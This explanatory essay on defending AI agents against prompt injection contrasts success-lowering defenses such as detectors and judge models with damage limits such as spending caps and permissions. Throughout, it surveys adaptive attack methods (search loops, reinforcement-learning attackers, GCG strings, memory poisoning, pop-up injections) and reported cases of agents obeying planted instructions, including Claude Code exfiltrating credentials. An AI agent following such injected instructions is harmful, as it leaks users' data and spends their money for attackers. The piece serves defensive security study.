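# Limiting damage versus lowering attack success in defenses against adaptive attackers

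## Adaptive attackers and the two parts of risk

Developers can defend AI systems by making attacks less likely to succeed, or by assuming that some will succeed and limiting the resulting harm, which engineers often call the blast radius. The choice between these approaches matters most when the attacker has studied the defense beforehand, because preparation can raise the chance of success but may not change the limit on harm.

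### Agents, tool calls and planted instructions

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that act on the outside world. Simon Willison (2023) described the usual arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The developer's prompt tells the model to write a line in a fixed format whenever it needs a tool, such as the name of a search function followed by the search terms. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and pastes the results into the model's next prompt. This exchange is a tool call. Because separate code carries out the model's request, a developer can add a check before the action happens.

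An email assistant for a small business owner might read the inbox, send mail from the owner's address and pay invoices from the company account. When the owner tells it to pay whatever is due, the software fetches a supplier's invoice and the model writes a payment request with an account number and an amount. A stranger could send an email that looks like an invoice but also contains instructions for the assistant to pay somebody else. The software puts the stranger's words into the same prompt as the owner's. If the model follows them, the stranger has spent the owner's money without access to the owner's computer.

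In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, or gets an unwitting user to pass it to the system, to make the system act for the attacker. The model is compromised once the attacker steers its output.

The weakness comes from how language models process text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. A language model has no comparable way to separate commands from data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including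 both the owner's request and the stranger's invoice. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain that a database parser can tell code from data because SQL has a formal structure, which natural language lacks.

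The stranger's email is an indirect injection, since the attacker has no access to the assistant and reaches it through content it will later read. An attacker can email the text or leave it on a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They also pointed out that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could forward the injection to other inboxes, like a computer worm, which would expose the business owner's customers too.

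A direct injection arrives in the user's own message, though the user may be innocent. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defenses check for departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user.

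A jailbreak is different from a prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Jailbreaks mostly yield content that could harm the public, while injections mostly harm particular users by leaking their data or acting in their name. Usage varies, though. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) illustrates the term with a translation program whose own user types a new instruction in place of the text to translate.

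### What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defense. Some attackers know the defense's design. Suppose the email assistant's developer repeats the owner's request after every email to keep the model on task. An attacker who knows this can present the fraudulent payment as a step that the request requires, so the reminder no longer works against the attack. Other attackers don't know the design and learn by trying. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that covers both cases. The attacker proposes several candidate texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. A person can run this loop by hand, or a search program or another language model can run it.

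How much the attacker sees at each turn matters. In the most permissive setting that Nasr and colleagues consider, the attacker has the model's full parameters and can compute how a small change to the input would shift the output. In a middle setting, the attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, and in the most restrictive setting, only the finished text. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may see even less, perhaps only whether the money arrives, but can still buy a copy of the product and practice on it.

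Many published evaluations leave all of this out. They use a static test, a fixed set of attacks that nobody adjusts to the defense, often ones that worked on earlier models. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate means little unless the evaluators also state how many attempts the attacker had. A low rate on a static test is evidence about the attacks tested, but only weak evidence about an attacker who will see the defense and write new ones. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have rates near zero.

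Computer security has long assumed that attackers know how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak, especially those of widely sold products, and they are slower and more expensive to replace than keys.

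The principle is harder for AI defenses to satisfy than for ciphers. When a cipher's design is public, its users can still keep a short key secret. A filter that looks for suspicious emails usually has no equivalent of the key, so an attacker who obtains the filter can privately test emails against it until one passes.

Not everyone accepts the principle in full. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder endorsed open design in their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, but they added a footnote, reproduced in the university lecture slides *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017). They wrote that some people accustomed to military security would still keep a design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. This argument has some force for AI agents. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks on a live system, and a developer who logs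 failed tool calls may catch them in the process. But this only supports making the attacker's work slower and riskier. It gives no reason to trust a defense that fails once the attacker knows how it works.

Nasr and colleagues also grant the attacker large amounts of computing power. They want to know whether a defense works at all, and they set aside how much effort it takes to break. They accept that some mechanisms, such as those in cryptography, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not qualify. Such a defense may still be useful to a small company, since few criminals are likely to use a day of cluster time to attack one inbox. This argument is much weaker for a product with a million users, where one working attack may succeed against all of them.

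### Likelihood and damage

NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk in its glossary as typically a function of two things, the likelihood that an event occurs and the harm that would follow if it did. The simplest such function is a product:

expected loss = p × H

Here p is the probability that an attacker compromises the agent over some period, and H is the average harm when that happens. The blast radius is the most harm the attacker could do with everything they can reach through the compromised model. For an agent with tools, David C finds it by imagining that the attacker has been handed those tools directly. With the email assistant, the attacker could read every message, write to anyone as the owner and empty the account. They might also get into the owner's other accounts, since many online services send password resets by email.

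Willison (2023) used the phrase "blast radius" early in the debate about prompt injection, in a December post titled *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* and subtitled "limit the blast radius". He saw no fix coming soon. He advised developers to assume that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, and then to work out how to limit the damage. His most definite recommendation was to prevent data theft by leaving no way for private content to get out wherever it mixes with untrusted content.

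The idea was already circulating without the phrase. In August of that year, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* described a bank's assistant that reads a customer's transactions, including one with an injection in its reference field, and then sends the customer's money to the attacker. It told organizations to design their systems so that they would be happy with the "worst case scenario" of whatever the application may do.

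By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that better training and safeguards had steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, but that the theoretical blast radius "only grows as capabilities and access expand". A year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access was now routine. In April 2026 it had held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

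The first half of this claim rests on testing, and the testers may not have attacked as hard as a real adversary would. The second half needs little testing, since an agent that does more of a person's work generally needs more of that person's access. A lower likelihood of a successful attack also does not settle whether users are safer, because if p drops to a tenth of its old value while H grows twentyfold, the expected loss doubles.

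Limiting damage in advance is much older than language models. One of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. In the paper's opening example, an airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent may print the full passenger list. A fraudster who fools the reservation agent therefore still does not get the list.

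The U.S. Department of Defense made the pessimism explicit in its 2021 guidance on zero trust, an approach to network security. Zero trust assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", and therefore continually limits access to what each user or program needs. David C describes a version for language models that came from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to pay bills from the company account, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

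### Two defenses for the email assistant

If the owner applied that rule strictly, the assistant would no longer be useful for invoices, most of which arrive by email from outside. The owner wants something milder and has at least two options.

One is a detector, a second model that estimates whether a new email contains instructions aimed at an AI system before the software pastes it into the prompt. The software withholds any email that scores above a threshold. This is a success-lowering defense because it makes compromise less likely, but it does nothing to reduce what the attacker can take if an injection gets past it.

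The other is a spending cap. The code that carries out payments keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take the month's total above $2,000. The owner pays larger bills personally. The cap is a damage limit, a control that limits the harm possible after compromise. It is also enforced outside the model, meaning ordinary code applies it whatever the model outputs.

To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose the account holds $20,000 and an attacker has a 10% chance each month of compromising the undefended assistant and emptying the account.

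| Defense | Expected loss, unprepared attacker | Expected loss, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 | 90% × $20,000 = $18,000 |
| Detector | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | 90% × $20,000 = $18,000 |
| Spending cap | 10% × $2,000 = $200 | 90% × $2,000 = $1,800 |

The two defenses reduce the expected loss from the unprepared attacker by the same amount, and using both would reduce it to $20. The adaptive attacker in the last column has practiced until the injection works nine times in ten, with or without the detector. Knowing about the cap helps this attacker much less. An attacker who learns that the limit is $2,000 can make sure to take all of it, but the code still blocks anything more. The example favors the cap by assuming that the code has no flaw and that the attacker wants only money. The detector may also work better against some attackers than it does in this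 example.

Each defense also reduces utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant still completes. The cap blocks payment of a genuine $3,000 invoice. The detector will sometimes withhold a genuine invoice too, because invoices are full of instructions about whom to pay and by when. The cap also covers only payments, so an attacker can still have the assistant forward the owner's entire inbox. Preventing that requires a separate limit on where the assistant may send mail.

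## Telling damage limits from defenses that lower attack success

Many real controls are harder to classify than a detector or a spending cap. Microsoft (2025) lists asking for the user's consent among its ways of preventing an attack's impact, but a user who clicks "yes" allows the full impact. To classify such controls, we need to specify which quantity each kind of defense changes.

### The definitions

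Let S be the event that an attacker compromises the agent during some period, such as a month, and let L be the loss over that period. Let D be the blast radius, taken here as the largest loss that anyone could cause through the actions the agent's environment permits. The environment here means the agent's tools, its permissions and the code around it. The expected loss has two parts:

E[L] = P(S) × E[L | S] + P(not S) × E[L | not S]

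E[L | S] is the average loss when a compromise happens, which the previous section called H. Suppose for now that loss arises only through compromise, so that the second part is zero. No loss can exceed D, so

E[L] = P(S) × E[L | S] ≤ P(S) × D

A success-lowering defense reduces P(S), and a damage limit reduces D.

The right-hand side is only an upper bound on the loss, so lowering it doesn't always lower the loss itself. A cap of $2,000 a month doesn't reduce the loss from a thief who takes $500 a month to avoid notice. D also depends on the length of the period, since the same cap allows $24,000 of theft in a year if nobody checks the account.

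Loss can also arise without an attacker, and Anthropic plans for careless users and for models that do damage nobody asked for. The second part of the sum is then above zero, but D limits it too, because D counts every action the environment permits, whatever the cause. Anthropic's example is a credential that never enters the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent runs. Nothing inside the sandbox can leak it, whether the cause is an attacker, a user or the model. An injection detector doesn't limit the damage that careless users or the model itself can cause.

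### Giving the attacker the model

A control is a damage limit if, assuming the attacker writes every output of the model, the worst the attacker could do is less harmful with the control than without it. A defense that only lowers attack success doesn't change this worst case, because it works by stopping the attacker from steering the output, and the test assumes the attacker already does.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) came close to running this test literally. The system restricts agents that click and type in a web browser. Rules about clicks don't work well, because a click on the same spot may open an email or delete one, depending on the page. But any click that changes something leads to a request to the website's server, and these requests have stable meanings. The website's developers list what each request does, and a browser extension checks every request against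 the permissions for the current task.

For the trial, the user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, so the extension allowed the agent to read and write issues. Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts that directly carried out the GitLab attacks in *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. The scripts tried, for example, to delete projects or register the attacker's access key, and the extension blocked all 12. Meng and colleagues used scripts because the benchmark's written injections were too weak to be informative. In their own runs without the extension, these injections achieved the attacker's goal less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models.

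The ceLLMate evaluation left out attacks that use only permitted actions. Several of the benchmark's attacks on a copy of Reddit consist of posting insults or scams, which an agent with permission to comment can do. So D under ceLLMate is whatever an attacker could achieve by reading and writing issues in the user's name, which is well above zero.

Assuming that the attacker controls the agent's output also exposes limits that hold for one action but not for many. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent may check out a shopping cart only if the total is under $50. The attacker can check out one $49 cart after another, so the rule caps total spending only if the software also limits the number of checkouts.

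### Hard cases

Requiring a person's approval falls between limiting damage and lowering attack success. If the email assistant must ask its owner before each payment, the owner is still asked even when the attacker writes every output. But this doesn't cap the loss, because the attacker also writes the assistant's explanation for the payment, and the owner may approve the worst payment available. Approval instead lowers the chance that a compromise leads to harm. If q is the chance that a compromise leads the owner to approve at least one harmful action, the ceiling on expected damage becomes P(S) × q × D.

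Some evidence suggests that q is often high. Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure is not an estimate of q, but it shows that users seldom refuse. Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which it calls approval fatigue. It responded with a sandbox in which the agent mostly works without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. Expertise also matters, since a programmer may recognize a destructive command, but Anthropic doesn't expect that of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general desk work. Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can try to deceive the person approving.

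Approval works better when it comes early. In ceLLMate, the user confirms a list of permissions and amounts once, before the agent opens any page, and the extension enforces that list until the user changes it. The user has therefore set D before an attacker's text reaches the agent.

A second model can also judge each action instead of a person. Claude Code has a mode in which a model approves commands, blocking about 0.4% of harmless commands and missing about 17% of "overeager" actions. Anthropic recommends using it as one layer inside a sandbox, never as a substitute for one. The judge has to read the agent's proposed action, so an attacker who controls the agent's output also controls text that the judge reads. It is simplest to treat the two models as one system, which the attacker compromises only by getting past both. The judge then lowers P(S), the probability that an attack succeeds,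 but doesn't change D, the damage a successful attack can do.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in DRIFT, a defense that restricts an agent's tool calls but also relies on a language model to spot instructions that conflict with the user's task. Injections adapted to the defended agent raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% with one agent model and from 3.9% to 9.0% with another. Those rates are still low, which may be due more to the restrictions on tool calls than to the language model that checks instructions.

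Ordinary code that checks the agent's output can either limit damage or only lower attack success. One way to steal data through a chatbot is to make it display an image whose web address belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen text. The user's browser sends the text to the attacker when it fetches the image. Microsoft blocks this technique in code, which limits damage because the technique fails whatever the model writes. A filter that searches the output for suspicious phrases is also code, but an attacker who controls the output can reword it, so the filter doesn't lower D. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases for this reason. Rules about actions can be bypassed too. When Meng and colleagues considered forbidding an agent to open the site Hacker News directly, they found that it could get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking a result.

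When a model sets an agent's permissions, it matters what that model has read. In ceLLMate, a language model picks permissions from a list that people wrote in advance, and it sees only that list and the user's request, so an attacker who controls the browsing agent can't influence the choice. This does limit the damage, but how much depends on the model's accuracy. Meng and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025 on 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, and each chose exactly the right permissions at least 94% of the time in every category. In some of the errors, the models granted permissions the task didn't need. For example, one model allowed the agent to add items to the shopping cart when the task was to put a sofa on a wishlist.

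Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, lets a model widen that policy after reading what the tools return. An attacker can plant text there, so only the part of the policy that the model cannot change counts as a damage limit. (Narisetty and colleagues aimed an attack at this model, and it didn't raise the success rate.)

Account bans act after the harm has begun. A company that bans a user for jailbreaking its chatbot limits what that account can do next, whatever the model outputs. The ban reduces D only over periods longer than the company takes to notice the jailbreak, and only if the user can't open another account. Bans do little against prompt injection, because a stranger who emails a false invoice needs no account with the assistant's provider. The nearest equivalent is to cancel the agent's own access. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session its own access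 token, so someone can cut off the agent without locking out the user. Someone still has to notice the attack first, and Anthropic warns that after a data theft the log may show only "a successful, authorized API call".

An undo function lowers D for harm it can reverse, provided the agent can't disable it or delete the backups. It doesn't help if the attacker has already read a password. Ma and colleagues point out that agents often take irreversible actions through their tools, such as paying bills, sending messages and sharing documents.

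Some architectures keep untrusted text from choosing actions, which both limits damage and lowers attack success. In CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, one model plans the steps from the user's request, while another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. An attacker who controls everything the reading model outputs can change a value, such as the amount on an invoice, but can't add a step to the plan. The design therefore limits the damage from a compromised reading model, and it lowers P(S) for the planning model because untrusted text never reaches it. If the attacker reaches the planner by another route, perhaps by tricking the user into pasting a prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the separation no longer helps, and only CaMeL's rules about which data may go where remain.

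### What counts as a successful attack

Whether a defense appears to lower attack success can depend on what testers count as a success. Suppose a developer puts an agent in a sandbox that blocks all unfamiliar web addresses. The agent is as easy to compromise as before, so testers will see no change if they count an attack as successful once the agent starts to follow planted instructions. If they count only attacks that get data to the attacker's server, they may see the success rate drop to zero.

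Evtimov and colleagues scored their agents at both layers. The agents began to carry out the planted instruction in 16% to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the rate fell from 50% at the first layer to 3.6% at the second. This gap arose because the agents weren't capable enough to finish the job, not because of any damage limit. The published version of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so defenders can't count on that protection now.

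Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, shows how a damage limit affects the two scores. Leong planted a document disguised as a compliance memo among a company's files. The document told the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In one session, the agent read the files and saved the rules it found to its long-term memory. In a later session, after the software had wiped the conversation, the user asked for a status email. All nine open-weight models in the main experiment saved the attacker's rule in every run. When Leong removed the tool for reading memories, the models still saved the rule, but eight of the nine never sent the attacker anything. Someone who saw only the count of completed thefts might wrongly conclude that the models had learned to resist.

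The limit was also narrower than that result suggests, because removing one tool closed one path to the harm but left another open. In separate runs, models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI found the planted instruction again in the company's files, and the attack succeeded 32.5% to 97.5% of the time.

Benchmarks that score completed actions therefore don't distinguish between the two kinds of defense. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent completes the attacker's task, and they compare filters and restrictions on tool calls on that single scale. This helps someone choosing between products, but a low score may mean that a filter removed the injection, that the model ignored it, that code blocked the payment the model tried to make, or that the model followed the injection but made a mistake. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that under the strict rule of AgentDojo,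 a widely used benchmark, a transfer to the wrong account is a failed attack, even though the agent was trying to do what the attacker wanted.

Some evaluations separate an agent's own resistance from the effect of the defense. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) distinguishes agents that resisted an injection from agents that issued the harmful call but had it refused by a defense. *Prismata* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded and, separately, how often the defense itself neutralized them, since agents sometimes ignore an injection without its help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a strict criterion, counting any diversion from the user's task as a success for the attacker, even if the attacker's goal fails.

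### Two similar distinctions

Microsoft sorts its defenses into prevention, detection and impact mitigation, and notes that a defense in any of these categories can be deterministic or probabilistic. Deterministic defenses, as Microsoft uses the term, guarantee that a particular attack will fail, while probabilistic ones make attacks less likely to work but may miss some. Most damage limits are ordinary code, but not every deterministic defense limits damage. For example, software that never shows the assistant any mail from unknown senders is deterministic. It lowers P(S) by closing one route to compromise, but leaves D unchanged for an attacker who finds another. ceLLMate's permissions do limit damage, even though a probabilistic model chooses them.

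Prevention and detection can each lower either the probability that an attack succeeds, P(S), or the damage it does, D. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, which is prevention that lowers P(S). Taking away the assistant's payment tool is also prevention, but it lowers D. A detector that screens incoming email lowers P(S), while a fraud alarm that freezes the bank account after unusual payments lowers D. With the alarm in place, an attacker can steal at most what doesn't set it off, plus what leaves the account before the freeze.

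### The argument for putting damage limits first

David C advises developers to rely more on safeguards that constrain a system's actions than on keeping malicious content away from the model. Anthropic likewise recommends designing the containment first and steering the model's behavior second. The argument for this order has four premises. If the first two hold, P(S) gets close to 1 against a determined attacker, so the ceiling P(S) × D gets close to D. Lowering D is then the main way to reduce the loss. If the last two also hold, developers can lower D with acceptable tradeoffs.

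1. Adaptive attackers keep finding ways to compromise the model. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues got past are the best-known evidence, and much weaker attackers make headway too. Ma and colleagues allowed theirs six rounds of revision and didn't reveal which defense was in place, yet against PIGuard, an injection detector, success rose from 0% to 28% when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. On the other hand, the same procedure reached only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the failure of past defenses doesn't prove that better-trained models will fail as well.

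2. Attackers can retry cheaply. Another email costs almost nothing. But a watchful company may notice the failed attempts and shut the attacker out before one succeeds.

3. Limits enforced outside the model, such as the spending cap, survive its compromise. Yet the code behind them can have flaws of its own, and an attacker may do harm entirely through permitted actions, as when a planted file made Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own, approved web address.

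4. Such limits leave enough utility. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and ROPE, a defense that checks where the values in a tool call came from, reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Costs can be far higher, though. Narisetty and colleagues, using a small model under attack, saw that share fall from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. The problem is worst for requests like "do everything on my to-do list", where outside text has to choose the action. On many of these, Ma and colleagues report, Progent and DRIFT let the agent do nothing but read, which stops the attacker and may stop the user's work too.

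## How adaptive attacks broke defenses meant to lower attack success

The case for putting damage limits first depends heavily on the claim that adaptive attackers keep finding ways to compromise the model. Evidence for this goes back to 2017, when researchers were trying to protect image-recognition programs.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered to make the classifier mislabel it, usually so slightly that people can't see the change. Attackers find the alteration using the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. They adjust the pixels to push the output toward a wrong label, recompute the gradient and repeat.

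By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attackers. Some didn't know that a detector existed, and some knew everything about it, including its parameters. Others knew only how the defender had trained it, so they trained a substitute, attacked that, and hoped the same images would fool the original.

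One of the ten detectors was a classifier retrained with an extra label for adversarial pictures. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, and it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into one mathematical function and attacked that. With full knowledge of each detector, they beat all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

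The most resistant detector shows how easily an evaluator can stop too early. It ran each picture through the network many times with random parts switched off, and it flagged pictures whose label kept changing. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They found that their formula gave the gradient search little to follow, so they wrote another that averaged over many random versions of the network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On color images, it needed changes five times larger than before, though still invisible to people. They considered this detector the only defense of the ten they hadn't completely broken.

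A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why many newer defenses had looked strong. The usual attacks follow the gradient, so a defense can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier is as easy to fool as ever. They found three ways in which this happens, and a way around each:

- Some defenses process the picture with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. These steps usually leave the picture almost unchanged, so the attacker can run the step normally but ignore it when computing the gradient.
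- Others add randomness, which makes the gradient different each time. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- Others use such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Four of the seven, when used on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack.

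By 2020, defenders knew they should test their own work with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen published defenses whose designers had attempted this. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully tuned to the defense.

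### Language models in 2025

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran the same kind of test on eight defenses for agents, including a trained detector, a warning in the agent's prompt, and fine-tuning on attacks that the agent had resisted. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), came from research on jailbreaks. It attaches a string of tokens to the planted instruction and swaps tokens in that string, guided by the gradient, to make the agent more likely to begin its reply by calling the attacker's tool.

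They then changed what the attack optimized to suit each defense. Against a detector, they also optimized the string to make the detector less likely to flag it. GCG strings usually look like gibberish, so against a filter that rejects improbable text, Zhan and colleagues used a variant that builds more readable strings. Another defense paraphrased outside text before the agent read it, which scrambles an optimized string. To get around this, they added a second string to make the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one.

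The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. The trained detector had flagged 61% of the original injections, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted ones with one agent and 10% with the other. With no defense, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time against one agent and 9% against the other, less often than the adapted attacks did against the defenses. But nobody had optimized the original injections, so this comparison doesn't show how much harder the defenses made the attacker's job. Both agents ran on small models, and the attacker could read the models' parameters, which outsiders can't do with most commercial products.

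The study that Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 was broader, and it included undefended models attacked just as hard. Its 12 defenses fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks text by its source. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage, found by optimization, that is meant to prevent jailbreaks.
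- **Training.** Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) and StruQ and MetaSecAlign (for prompt injections) train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that run alongside the model.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

Nasr and colleagues had four kinds of attack and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defense. In the search attack, two language models ran the loop described earlier, one rewriting attempts and the other scoring them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had five tries per session, and training adjusted its weights to make better attacks more likely. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense, so it did some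 of the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do.

The researchers used a gradient attack, again GCG, only against RPO. They consider such attacks unreliable for language models because text, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't change by tiny amounts. Finally, more than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defense was running.

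MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it with the search attack. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. The gradient attack reached 96% against RPO. The table gives the search attack's results for defenses added to two commercial models, with "Fixed" referring to AgentDojo's standard injection.

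| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
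| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

In the top row, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed injection without any added defense, so a company could add a worthless filter to it, run the standard test and truthfully report a 0% attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues' lowest fixed-attack figure for Spotlighting, 1%, has the same problem, because it came from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections.

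Under adaptive attack, most of the defenses on Gemini did little better than no defense. PIGuard did best, with an attack success rate of 71%, but the agent's utility fell by almost half. The GPT-5 Mini results are less clear. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses don't make a model more robust, yet Spotlighting appears to have cut attack success from 75% to 47%. Some of that gap may be chance, since they ran the attack on only 80 scenarios and report that the search varies a lot from run to run.

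Human contestants did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. This comparison favors the contestants, however, because up to several hundred people were trying. In the contest's MELON challenge, the defense reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one contestant still succeeded, but such a reduction would matter against an attacker who gets only a few attempts.

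### Web agents in 2026

The injections in these studies mostly came from researchers, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started mainly from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. They planted these injections in rewritten copies of the pages and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks each. The unmodified injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When a language model could revise each injection using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts, the success rates rose to between 30.66% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 95.41% (Kimi K2).

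Those agents had no separate defense, so the results concern the models' own resistance. Chen and colleagues also put a detector in front of one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They had trained the detector on pairs of pages that differed only in whether an injection was present, so that it couldn't rely on topics or layouts that tend to go with attacks. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. Against adapted injections, it lowered the success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%, and in nearly all the successful attacks it had failed to block the page.

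*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defenses for agents that look at screenshots. The attacks were pop-ups that looked routine, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The button led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a malicious download, but the screenshot didn't show where it led. A language model that knew how each defense worked could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, both against agents that saw only screenshots and against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

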